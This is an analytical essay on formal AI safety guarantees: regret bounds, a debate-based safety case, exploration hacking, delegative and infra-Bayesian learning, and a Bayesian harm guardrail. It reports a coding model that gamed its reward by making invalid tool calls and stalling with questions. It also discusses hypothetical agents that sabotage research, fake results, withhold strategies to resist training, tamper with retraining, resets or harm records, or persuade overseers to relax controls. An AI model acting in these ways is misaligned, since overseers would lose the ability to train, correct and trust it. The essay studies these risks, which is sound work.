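A bigger obstacle is that nobody can compute the exact objective, U_t, because it may take years to find out whether a decision was good. Christiano acknowledges this, and proposed the low-stakes case partly to separate the problem of finding a good objective from the problem of preventing rare disasters. Even when every decision is low-stakes, a system could do great harm through thousands of small steps that nobody understands.

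*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the company Cursor retrains on users' responses as often as every five hours. At first the developers discarded training examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool. The model learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The developers fixed both problems by changing the reward. Continued training on the old reward would not have removed either habit, because that reward favored them.

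### Working out the gap

If the hidden constant is 1, k = 1,000 and T = 10⁸, the gap ρk√T is 10⁷ρ. To keep the gap below 1% of a fixed total value V, ρ has to be below 10⁻⁹ of V. If V is the $10 billion value of a company, no decision may cost more than $10. With the smaller convex bound, the gap is about 316,000ρ and the limit rises to about $316.

No system can lose more than ρ per decision, or 10⁸ρ in total, so Christiano's bound is only ten times smaller than the largest possible loss. For fewer than k² decisions (a million in this example), the bound guarantees nothing.

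A longer deployment can make the gap more or less serious, depending on what it is compared with. In the table, the fixed total is a billion times ρ, while the growing total increases by ρ with each decision.

| Decisions T | Gap ρk√T | Share of the fixed total | Share of the growing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁶ρ | 0.1% | 100% |
| 10⁸ | 10⁷ρ | 1% | 10% |
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ρ | 10% | 1% |
| 10¹² | 10⁹ρ | 100% | 0.1% |

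The last column supports Christiano's remark that the gap becomes small if a system stays in use for long enough. The remark applies to quantities that build up with use, such as revenue or time saved. But when the quantity is a fixed total, such as a company's survival or a town's population, the guarantee weakens as the deployment gets longer.

Latencies in real products can be far above 1,000. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that a model for suggesting code edits handles over 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a new version and collecting data from it takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which makes k about 25 to 33 million. With k at 25 million, ρk√T drops below the largest possible loss only after more than 4,000 years of use. The smaller bound ρ√(kT) does so within hours, and after a year it limits the average loss to about 1.3% of ρ per request.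 If the convex theorem applied to this model, that would be a good guarantee, because a bad suggestion usually distracts a programmer only for a moment, but the same percentage would be much less reassuring if ρ were a death.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds Christiano's idea into a longer argument. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system will be safe where people plan to use it. The four researchers, then at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and then reset the datacentre.

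The agent is slightly better than humans at this work, so people cannot easily check its answers. The developers therefore train it through debate. Two AI debaters argue about an answer, and a model that simulates human judgment picks the winner, which receives a reward. If lies are easier to expose than to defend, honesty should be the best strategy. During deployment, debates about the agent's own actions supply the reward for further training.

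Buhl and colleagues say a developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher level, ε, during deployment.
4. An agent with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this deployment.

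Christiano's argument underlies claims 3 and 4. Because debate gives an imperfect objective, Buhl and colleagues add a term for its errors, and the regret bound becomes

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big).$$

The second term grows in proportion to T, so the bound is no longer sublinear. With ε′ = 0.0001, this term allows an average loss of ρ/10,000 per decision, however long training continues. For k = 1,000, it is only 10⁴ρ after 10⁸ decisions, far less than the first term, but it exceeds the first term after 10¹⁴ decisions.

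### Which outputs are wrong

With an error rate of 0.0001, 100 of a million outputs may be misaligned, and they could be any 100. They could be wrong page numbers in minor reports or, if exactly 100 outputs affect the code that retrains the agent, all of those. The alignment team at UK AISI writes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as random draws from the data, but a sufficiently advanced model might choose where they occur.

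Buhl and colleagues allow for this by assuming that every error is as harmful as a highly competent adversary could make it. Let Z be the smallest number of bad actions that could sabotage the research. Claim 4 requires that the agent be very unlikely to take Z bad actions in one run of the datacentre.

That likelihood depends on how the errors cluster. The table assumes a million actions per run and an average error rate of 0.0001.

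| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance of sabotage if errors are independent | Highest chance if only the average rate is limited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | 100% |
| 200 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁷ | 50% |
| 10,000 | Negligible | 1% |

The last column comes from Markov's inequality. An agent that behaves perfectly in half of its runs and takes 200 bad actions in each of the others has an average error rate of exactly 0.0001. Buhl and colleagues propose to support claim 4 with a calculation that uses probability distributions for the error rate, and that calculation would have to allow for bad actions being clustered in some of the runs.

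Retraining offers no protection until the first update. If k is 1,000 and Z is 200, an agent that starts to sabotage its work can finish before training corrects anything. The sketch calls for updates that are frequent enough, which here means that k must be well below Z.

### Where the safety conclusion comes from

Claims 1 to 3 establish only that errors are rare. In the table, the same agent with the same error rate is almost certain to cause harm when Z is 1, and almost certain not to when Z is 200 and its errors are independent. The safety conclusion therefore depends on Claim 4. To show that Z is high, Buhl and colleagues propose threat modeling, in which people work out how an attacker might succeed, and a regret theorem cannot replace it.

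In a reply below the forum version of UK AISI's sketch, one of its authors calls claim 4 "the weakest part". The author singles out the risk that the planned setup will not hold, for instance because the agent persuades people to relax it or interferes with its own retraining. The author says the team spent less time on this claim because it hoped to move on to high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument.

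A high Z also doesn't imply a low ρ. Suppose 200 bad actions destroy the project and 199 have no effect. By Christiano's definition, the first 199 lose no value, because U_t is calculated as if an aligned system takes over after each one and never takes the 200th. The 200th loses the project's full value, so ρ equals that value and the bound is vacuous. Training on even an exact objective of this kind wouldn't discourage the first 199. A developer therefore can't establish the low-stakes condition for the regret bound just by showing that sabotage takes many steps.

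Resetting the datacentre helps because each run starts again from zero bad actions. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might tamper with the reset or coordinate across runs. Bad actions could then build up over many runs, and the relevant number would be their total over the whole deployment.

### Exploration guarantees

Claim 1 faces a different problem because reinforcement learning can strengthen only high-reward behavior that the model has tried. A model might avoid certain outputs that would earn a high reward so that training does not make them more common. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In a debate, for example, one debater might never point out a certain flaw in the other's argument.

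A standard policy gradient shows why training would not correct this. Suppose the model chooses output a with probability p_a, computed from a score s_a by the usual softmax rule. If r_a is the reward for a and r̄ is the average reward, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r]}{\partial s_a} \;=\; p_a\,(r_a-\bar r).$$

If p_a is one in a billion, the push toward that output is a billionth of the difference in reward. Over ten million debates, there is only about a 1% chance that the output appears even once. The reward curve flattens, and the developers may conclude that the debaters have reached a global equilibrium when one of them has simply never tried a better strategy. (A dogmatic prior protects itself in much the same way.)

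This weakens the regret argument too. Christiano's conjecture compares the system with the best model that training can find, and a model that controls what it tries also influences what training can find. Such a model could have low regret by that standard and still be far from aligned.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not giving up substantial reward by leaving strategies untried. One idea is to freeze one debater and train the other against it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Another idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model to see how much reward further exploration could bring. They say nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap in the sketch.

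A critic in the same discussion doubts that a complete solution would be much easier than alignment itself. For example, a model might know a password that a judge could check. If the password is 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, so trial and error would never produce it, however large the reward. A full guarantee would have to ensure that the model reveals anything it knows that people can verify. Buhl and colleagues hope that this is at least a better-defined problem than detecting a model's hidden intentions.

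Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exploration Hacking* that language models can be made to resist reinforcement learning in this way, and warn that such resistance could undermine safety cases based on debate. OpenAI has also reported that some of its models reason so elaborately about their situation that researchers found it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

### High-stakes settings and later work

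Christiano and Buhl et al. both state the low-stakes condition openly, so a reader who takes their arguments as general safety guarantees has ignored that condition. Buhl et al. write that claim 4 fails by definition in a high-stakes setting. Claim 3 also fails, because the first serious error may come before any retraining. Buhl et al. consider the overall argument "not strong with current techniques", but they think early, carefully contained systems could be low-stakes and still do valuable alignment research.

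They also discuss two possible extensions to high-stakes settings. The agent could generate many candidate actions and put them through debate before taking any, which would reduce regret but only partly repair claim 4. Developers could also use methods developed against exploration hacking to find the situations in which a model behaves badly, then train on them in advance.

The sketch already checks the final research paper more strictly by requiring it to pass n separate debates. Suppose a false paper has a 10% chance of passing one debate. If the debates fail independently, its chance of passing all six of six debates is one in a million. But if 10% of false papers exploit a bias that fools the judge every time, the chance stays at 10% however many debates there are. Konstantinos Voudouris of UK AISI found that debaters can exploit systematic biases in judges and make debate backfire,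 according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

Claim 2 depends on a debate method that was still unpublished when the sketch appeared. In earlier methods, a dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find its flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents the new method. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each, and the prover then chooses which of them to debate further. The method needs a stability condition to give useful answers, roughly that small changes in the probabilities don't change the final answer. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest argument.

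In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the sketch, said that there is still no good solution to such arguments and that no current method of this kind definitely works at scale. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes theory can give more confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) also leaves open whether debate works in practice, although it rates debate as unusually resistant to models that only pretend to be aligned.

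*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more broadly for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have tended to justify a system after building it. Researchers who started from the hazards would work on claim 4 first.

A newer paper, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), does deal with errors in the worst possible places. It studies computations that rely on many outside answers, such as human judgments, and assumes that the final output stays the same even if any ε-fraction of those answers changes. To defend a false output, an AI system must then get more than an ε-fraction of the answers wrong, and random checks can catch this. With ε = 0.01, checking 500 answers at random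 finds an error more than 99% of the time.

In the full method, the checker also returns the system to a saved state between questions so that the system can't use earlier questions to adapt its answers. A false output then passes at most a third of the time, and repeating the check lowers the chance further. Unlike debate, the method doesn't need an honest AI system on the checker's side. It fails if the system can store information that the rewinding doesn't erase, and it doesn't cover tasks where one wrong character changes the result, such as writing a computer program.

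### What a developer can claim

The claim that continued training keeps the system aligned is stronger than either argument supports. For convex losses, a developer could claim that if the training objective is exact and no decision can lose more than ρ in utility, the system's total utility will be within a constant times ρk√T of an aligned system's. For neural networks, the developer could only conjecture this.

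A developer who wants to make a claim about catastrophe needs to show that no N outputs in one run, however the system chooses them, could cause unacceptable harm, and to give evidence that the system will almost never make more than N errors in a run. Facts about the deployment have to support the first part, which is false for the dosing agent even at N = 1 because a single wrong dose can kill a patient. The sketch's first three claims could help support the second part if someone finds a way to provide exploration guarantees.

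## Claims made for Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents

When a single wrong dose can kill, an agent has to be safe from its first decision because retraining would come too late. One research programme aims to prove this kind of safety before anyone runs the agent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) proposes a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that researchers could use to prove that a particular design is aligned. Regret bounds are among the formal criteria that a capable agent would have to meet.

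Kosoy claims only that such a proof reduces the problem to becoming confident in the model's assumptions, not that it brings absolute confidence. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. Someone still has to check that the assumptions hold in the system as built.

In the agenda, Kosoy seeks regret bounds because they hold in each environment of a class, while a Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed to do well only on average. Kosoy also lists obstacles to this approach. If the hypotheses include every computable environment, some pairs pose a Heaven-or-Hell problem, and no regret bound is possible. If the hypotheses are simple enough to compute with, the true environment is probably not among them.

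Another obstacle remains even without traps. Suppose an agent earns reward only after typing a secret string of 20 binary digits, and finds out whether the string was right only at the end. It can always start again, and an agent that knows the string can get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps. The environment takes little more than 20 bits to describe. One might hope for a regret bound that grows only with these two small numbers. But an agent that doesn't know the string needs about 500,000 attempts on average, or 10 million steps. (This is consistent with the UCRL2 bound, which also grows with the number of states, here over a million.)

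Kosoy also warns that a guarantee about what the agent observes, such as recorded deaths, doesn't automatically carry over to actual deaths.

### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, deals with traps by letting the agent hand any decision to an advisor. The agent starts with N hypotheses. Each is a pair, made up of a Markov decision process and a policy that the advisor might follow in it. In every pair the advisor has to be "ε-sane", which means two things:

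- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run.
- In every state, the advisor takes an optimal action with a probability above ε.

The agent then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random from the current beliefs, and plan to follow its optimal policy for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, check all the remaining hypotheses. If any of them gives the advisor zero probability of taking this action in this state, let the advisor decide.
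3. Update the beliefs on the new state and on anything the advisor did, and discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold.

The method works because the advisor's behavior shows which actions are safe. As long as the agent has not discarded the true hypothesis, any action it takes by itself is one the real advisor might have taken, so that action can't be a trap.

Reward at step t counts for γ^t, so the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If γ is close enough to 1, the expected regret under each of the N hypotheses is below

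$$C\left(N^6\,\ln N\,\Big(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+A\Big)(\bar t+1)(1-\gamma)\right)^{1/4},$$

where A is the number of actions, t̄ is roughly how many steps' worth of reward a recoverable mistake costs, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

With ten hypotheses, five actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 9 and a generous C = 1, the bound drops below the largest possible regret only once the agent looks ahead about 345 million steps. It falls to 0.01 at about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ steps. With a bound of 0.01, the earlier argument about traps, adapted to discounting, limits the chance of a complete trap within the first 1/(1 − γ) steps to about 2.7%. Under Kosoy's second bound, the advisor makes at most about 610 million decisions with probability at least 98%, which is a tiny share of the total but still a large workload.

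| Check | What the theorem gives | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the permitted loss | Regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1 | Few hypotheses and a very long horizon, fixed in advance |
| Irreversible actions | Regret against an optimal policy that follows its own path | An advisor who never takes a trap |
| Average or single run | A bound on expected regret, which Markov's inequality converts | Nothing further, since regret is never negative here |
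| Dependence on a prior | A bound under each hypothesis | The real environment and the real advisor together form one of the N pairs |

Kosoy first proves a Bayesian bound on the average over N equally weighted hypotheses, then multiplies it by N to get a bound for each hypothesis. Multiplying by N is the same as dividing by p = 1/N, the step described in the discussion of wrong priors. This is partly why the bound roughly triples when N goes from ten to twenty.

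The advisor must never take a trap, so a surgeon who makes a fatal slip once in a million operations is not ε-sane for any ε. The safety test also depends on probabilities of exactly zero. If a developer models the advisor with a neural network that ends in a softmax, every action gets some probability, and the test passes them all, including the fatal ones that the real advisor always avoids. The theorem excludes such a model because it gives the advisor some chance of taking a trap, but a developer implementing the algorithm could easily overlook this.

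### Hypotheses that are sets

Delegation still requires the truth to be one of the hypotheses. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) proposed infra-Bayesianism to weaken this requirement. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns one probability to each outcome, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, any of which could be right, and the right one can change from day to day.

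In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) introduces the idea with two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the second holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people would pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever color they bet on. No single probability for red can explain this, since a low probability of red means a high probability of black, but a set of probabilities can. If the chance of red is between 40% and 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth at least $40, and so is the same bet on black. An agent that values each choice by its worst case would pay up to $40 for either bet, and up to $50 for a bet on the first urn.

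The agent therefore chooses the action with the best worst case. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy compares this to playing against an adversary who selects the distribution from the set. The agent assumes the worst only within a hypothesis. It has many hypotheses and learns from data which to rely on.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret to match. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a set M(a) of outcome distributions. It is true if, at every step and after every history, the actual distribution lies in the set for the action taken. The worst-case value f^M(a) is the lowest average reward that M(a) allows. The regret against M is

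$$\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\,\max_a f^M(a)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where θ is an environment and r_t the reward at step t. The comparator earns only the best worst-case value, even if the real environment is much kinder. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret against all of them earns nearly as much as the most favorable true one promises.

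### A two-dose example

In the earlier example of false models, dose A had an average benefit of 0.6 and dose B of 0.5. A Bayesian agent could settle on a model that was right about dose B and wrong about dose A. Replace the two false models with two sets:

- Hypothesis 1 puts the benefit of dose A between 0.5 and 0.7, and allows anything from 0 to 1 for dose B.
- Hypothesis 2 puts the benefit of dose B between 0.4 and 0.6, and allows anything for dose A.

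Both hypotheses are now true, although neither describes the whole environment. Dose A gives the best worst-case value under hypothesis 1, which is 0.5, and dose B gives the best under hypothesis 2, which is 0.4. An agent with sublinear regret against both hypotheses therefore averages at least 0.5 per patient in the long run.

An agent that always gives dose B also averages 0.5, so it has no regret against either hypothesis. Its ordinary regret is 100,000 over a million patients, as in the Bayesian example. The guarantee does help if conditions get worse. If the benefit of dose B later falls to 0.3, hypothesis 1 is still true, and the agent has to switch to dose A to keep its regret low.

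The strength of the guarantee depends on the width of the set. The table assumes that the hypothesis for dose A is centered on the true value of 0.6, that it does not constrain dose B, and that regret is at most 1,000.

| Range for dose A | Guaranteed average | Total benefit guaranteed over a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 to 0.61 | 0.59 | 589,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.5 | 499,000 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.3 | 299,000 |
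| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first hypothesis guarantees almost everything dose A can provide, but it becomes false once resistant bacteria lower the benefit to 0.58. The last hypothesis can't be false, but it guarantees nothing. Designers who use sets don't need an exact model, though they still have to decide how wrong the model could be.

For two doses, an ordinary algorithm for adversarial bandits already gives this kind of guarantee. Its regret is measured against the best single dose in hindsight, which earns at least its worst-case value at every step. The new theory is useful when there are too many actions to try one by one.

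### The rates and what they leave open

Kosoy gives a medical example with many actions. Each month, a doctor sets the doses of several drugs for a patient with three symptoms. Studies have shown how the first symptom depends on the doses, apart from one unknown number for each patient, and how the third depends on the doses and the other two symptoms. The second symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands, so the hypotheses leave it open. Regret is then of order √T, up to logarithms, or of order log T if a positive gap separates the hypotheses in a certain sense.

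The algorithm keeps the hypotheses that fit the data so far and picks the one with the highest worst-case value. It repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results can rule out more hypotheses. This is again optimism in the face of uncertainty, applied to whole hypotheses. Worst-case reasoning within each hypothesis doesn't make exploration cautious. The agent may try a dangerous dose because one remaining hypothesis implies a good result even in the worst case.

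Appel and Kosoy extend the theory to any class of such hypotheses that meets certain conditions. Their algorithm makes its predictions with an artificial betting market. One bettor backs each hypothesis, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually have more than the total wealth, which is impossible. An additional bettor profits when the predicted reward is too high. Without this bettor, the market could keep predicting a reward of 0.9 from an action that earns 0.8, because that prediction is consistent with a true hypothesis that the reward is at least 0.7. The error that the market allows grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so adding more increases it only slightly.

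For episodic problems with H steps, S states, A actions and T episodes, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithms. In the hospital-stay example (H = 10, S = 10, A = 5), suppose rewards are rescaled so that a stay earns at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret after about 500,000 stays, and at a million stays it is still 71% of that maximum. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

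Neither paper solves the problem of traps. The episodic result relies on resets. In the bandit results, each action has the same set at every step, so a true hypothesis must allow for all the damage earlier actions could have done. In the antibiotic example, the best dose starts with an average reward of 0.9, but resistance can permanently lower it to 0.7. A true hypothesis can therefore guarantee at most 0.7, even though a careful agent would earn 0.9. In Heaven or Hell, every action earns nothing after the wrong button, so every true hypothesis has a worst-case value of zero, and the regret bound holds but is useless.

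Both papers bound expected regret, and Kosoy leaves a high-probability version to future work. Markov's inequality can't derive one from the expected bound, because the comparator isn't optimal and regret can therefore be negative. Suppose the guaranteed value is 0.3 per patient and the best dose earns 0.6. An agent that earns 0.6 per patient in half of all runs and nothing in the other half averages 0.3, so it fully meets the guarantee.

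### A first implementation

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, built for small problems without states. In one test, the first arm pays off with a chance of 30% to 70% and the second with a chance of 40% to 80%, and these chances can change at every step. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps doing better, because an adversary could be making that arm look attractive.

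In the second test, one arm pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the 70% arm also occasionally produces a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent considers both the safe and risky worlds possible but assigns them no probabilities. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the action with the highest expected reward.

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
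|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most of the catastrophes that a badly wrong prior caused. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did equally well, so the benefit is protection against a wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which is what an agent loses by choosing the worse arm 99 times. A hospital might gladly accept that loss if the catastrophe is a death.

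These results provide little evidence about the theorems. The worlds were tiny, the designers had included the catastrophe among the hypotheses, and the wrong prior was off by a factor of 99. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their regret bounds are still linear.

### Kosoy and Taylor on irreversible choices

Worst-case reasoning does not solve the two-button problem, and Kosoy and Jessica Taylor have argued online about how a theory of agents should handle it. Kosoy holds that no agent can learn a class containing both worlds, so the theory has to exclude at least one. Taylor would keep both worlds and drop the requirement that the agent eventually do well in every environment. The agent would instead maximize expected value under a fixed prior, as AIXI does. Taylor thinks learning theory suits bounded optimization problems, which do not include steering a civilization.

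Taylor's best argument is that some choices are irreversible. A theorem that assumes there are no such choices can't help an agent that faces one, but a good prior can. Taylor accepts that specifying the right prior directly would be hard, and that learning theory might give useful intuitions about it.

Kosoy's best argument is that optimality under a prior gives no reason to expect success in this universe. Agents with simple priors often do very badly in particular worlds, for example because of Bayesian paranoia. Kosoy suspects that rationality involves some optimism from the start. The first people to experiment with electricity or chemical reactions knew too little physics to rule out a disaster, but had few other ways to learn. Taylor replied that a good prior needn't be a coincidence, since evolution tried many and kept those that worked. They nearly agreed that the existence of any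 simple prior that works well here still needs explaining.

Another point Kosoy made counts against using regret as a measure of danger. Suppose a fair coin inside the environment decides which button leads to Heaven. There is then only one environment, and no policy can do better than guessing. An agent that guesses has zero regret, but its chance of ending up in Hell is still 50%. The original version has regret of T/2 only because the theory represents the same ignorance as two possible environments instead of one random one.

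For a single irreversible decision, Taylor's criterion seems more relevant, because the regret criterion can't be met without further information. But a hospital can't easily check whether a prior is good. Delegation partly combines the two views, since a person supplies the missing knowledge. Kosoy said in the exchange that even if regret bounds no longer defined intelligence, they would be useful for guaranteeing that human knowledge and values reach the AI.

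### Bounding the chance of harm

A safety argument can also bound the probability of harm directly, without using regret. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a guardrail that checks each action before the agent takes it. The guardrail assigns a prior probability to each theory in a list of theories about the world and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It rejects an action if the chance of harm under any sufficiently plausible theory is above a threshold C.

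The definition of "plausible" makes the theorem work. Rank the theories by their current probability. The guardrail consults a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and p_t its probability at step t. As in Liu and Li's analysis of Thompson sampling, the expected value of 1/p_t never rises. It follows that the chance of p_t ever falling below δp is at most δ. The combined probability in the rule is never more than 1, so if α is below δp, the guardrail consults the true theory at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ. In that case,

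$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{i\ \text{consulted}} \mathbb{P}(\text{harm} \mid \text{theory } i)$$

for every action, and no action that passes has a true chance of harm above C.

This result does well on the first three checks. Over T decisions, the chance of any harm is at most δ + TC. With δ = 0.01 and C = 10⁻⁸, this bound is 2% over a million decisions. The guardrail requires no dangerous exploration, and the bound covers the single run that will take place. The result also covers irreversible harm if the definition of harm includes delayed consequences and the agent can safely do nothing when the guardrail rejects every action.

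The fourth check is harder. If the true theory's prior probability, p, is zero, no value of α is small enough for the guarantee to hold. If p is 0.001 and δ is 0.01, α has to be below 0.00001. The guardrail then includes every theory with a current probability of at least 0.00001, and any one of them can be enough to block an action. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can calculate p, and a cautious designer would choose an even smaller α.

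Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. The test used ten arms, at most 25 steps, and 1,024 equally likely theories, one of them true. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages over all the theories. But the guarantee is vacuous here for any α above about 0.001, so the theorem gives no useful bound for settings near the middle of the range. With large α, the guardrail also usually underestimated the chance of harm from the most dangerous actions, which was actually 50%.

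They list further problems they have not solved. A real system would estimate these probabilities with a neural network, and the agent proposing actions might learn to find the network's errors. The data may also record harm incorrectly. As long as the records are accurate, a theory that predicts harm and a theory that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well. Once someone tampers with the records, the second theory fits better. The guardrail can help prevent the first act of tampering if α is small enough to keep both theories under consideration and the true theory counts tampering as harm.

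### Wording the claims

Each of these results supports a claim if the wording includes its conditions.

| Result | Claim that it supports |
|---|---|
| A proof within the learning-theoretic agenda | If the system as built satisfies the model's assumptions, it has the property that the proof establishes. |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | If the real environment and the real advisor form one of the N hypotheses, and the advisor is ε-sane, the agent's expected regret is below the stated bound for the horizon chosen in advance. |
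| Infra-Bayesian regret bounds | If every outcome distribution stays within the sets of some hypothesis in the class, the agent's expected total reward is at least T times that hypothesis's best worst-case value, minus a term of order √T, up to logarithms. |
| Optimality under a chosen prior | Anyone who shares the prior should expect no other agent to do better on average. |
| The Bayesian harm bound | If the true theory's prior probability is above α/δ, and the guardrail computes its probabilities exactly, then with probability at least 1 − δ it never passes an action whose chance of harm is above C. |
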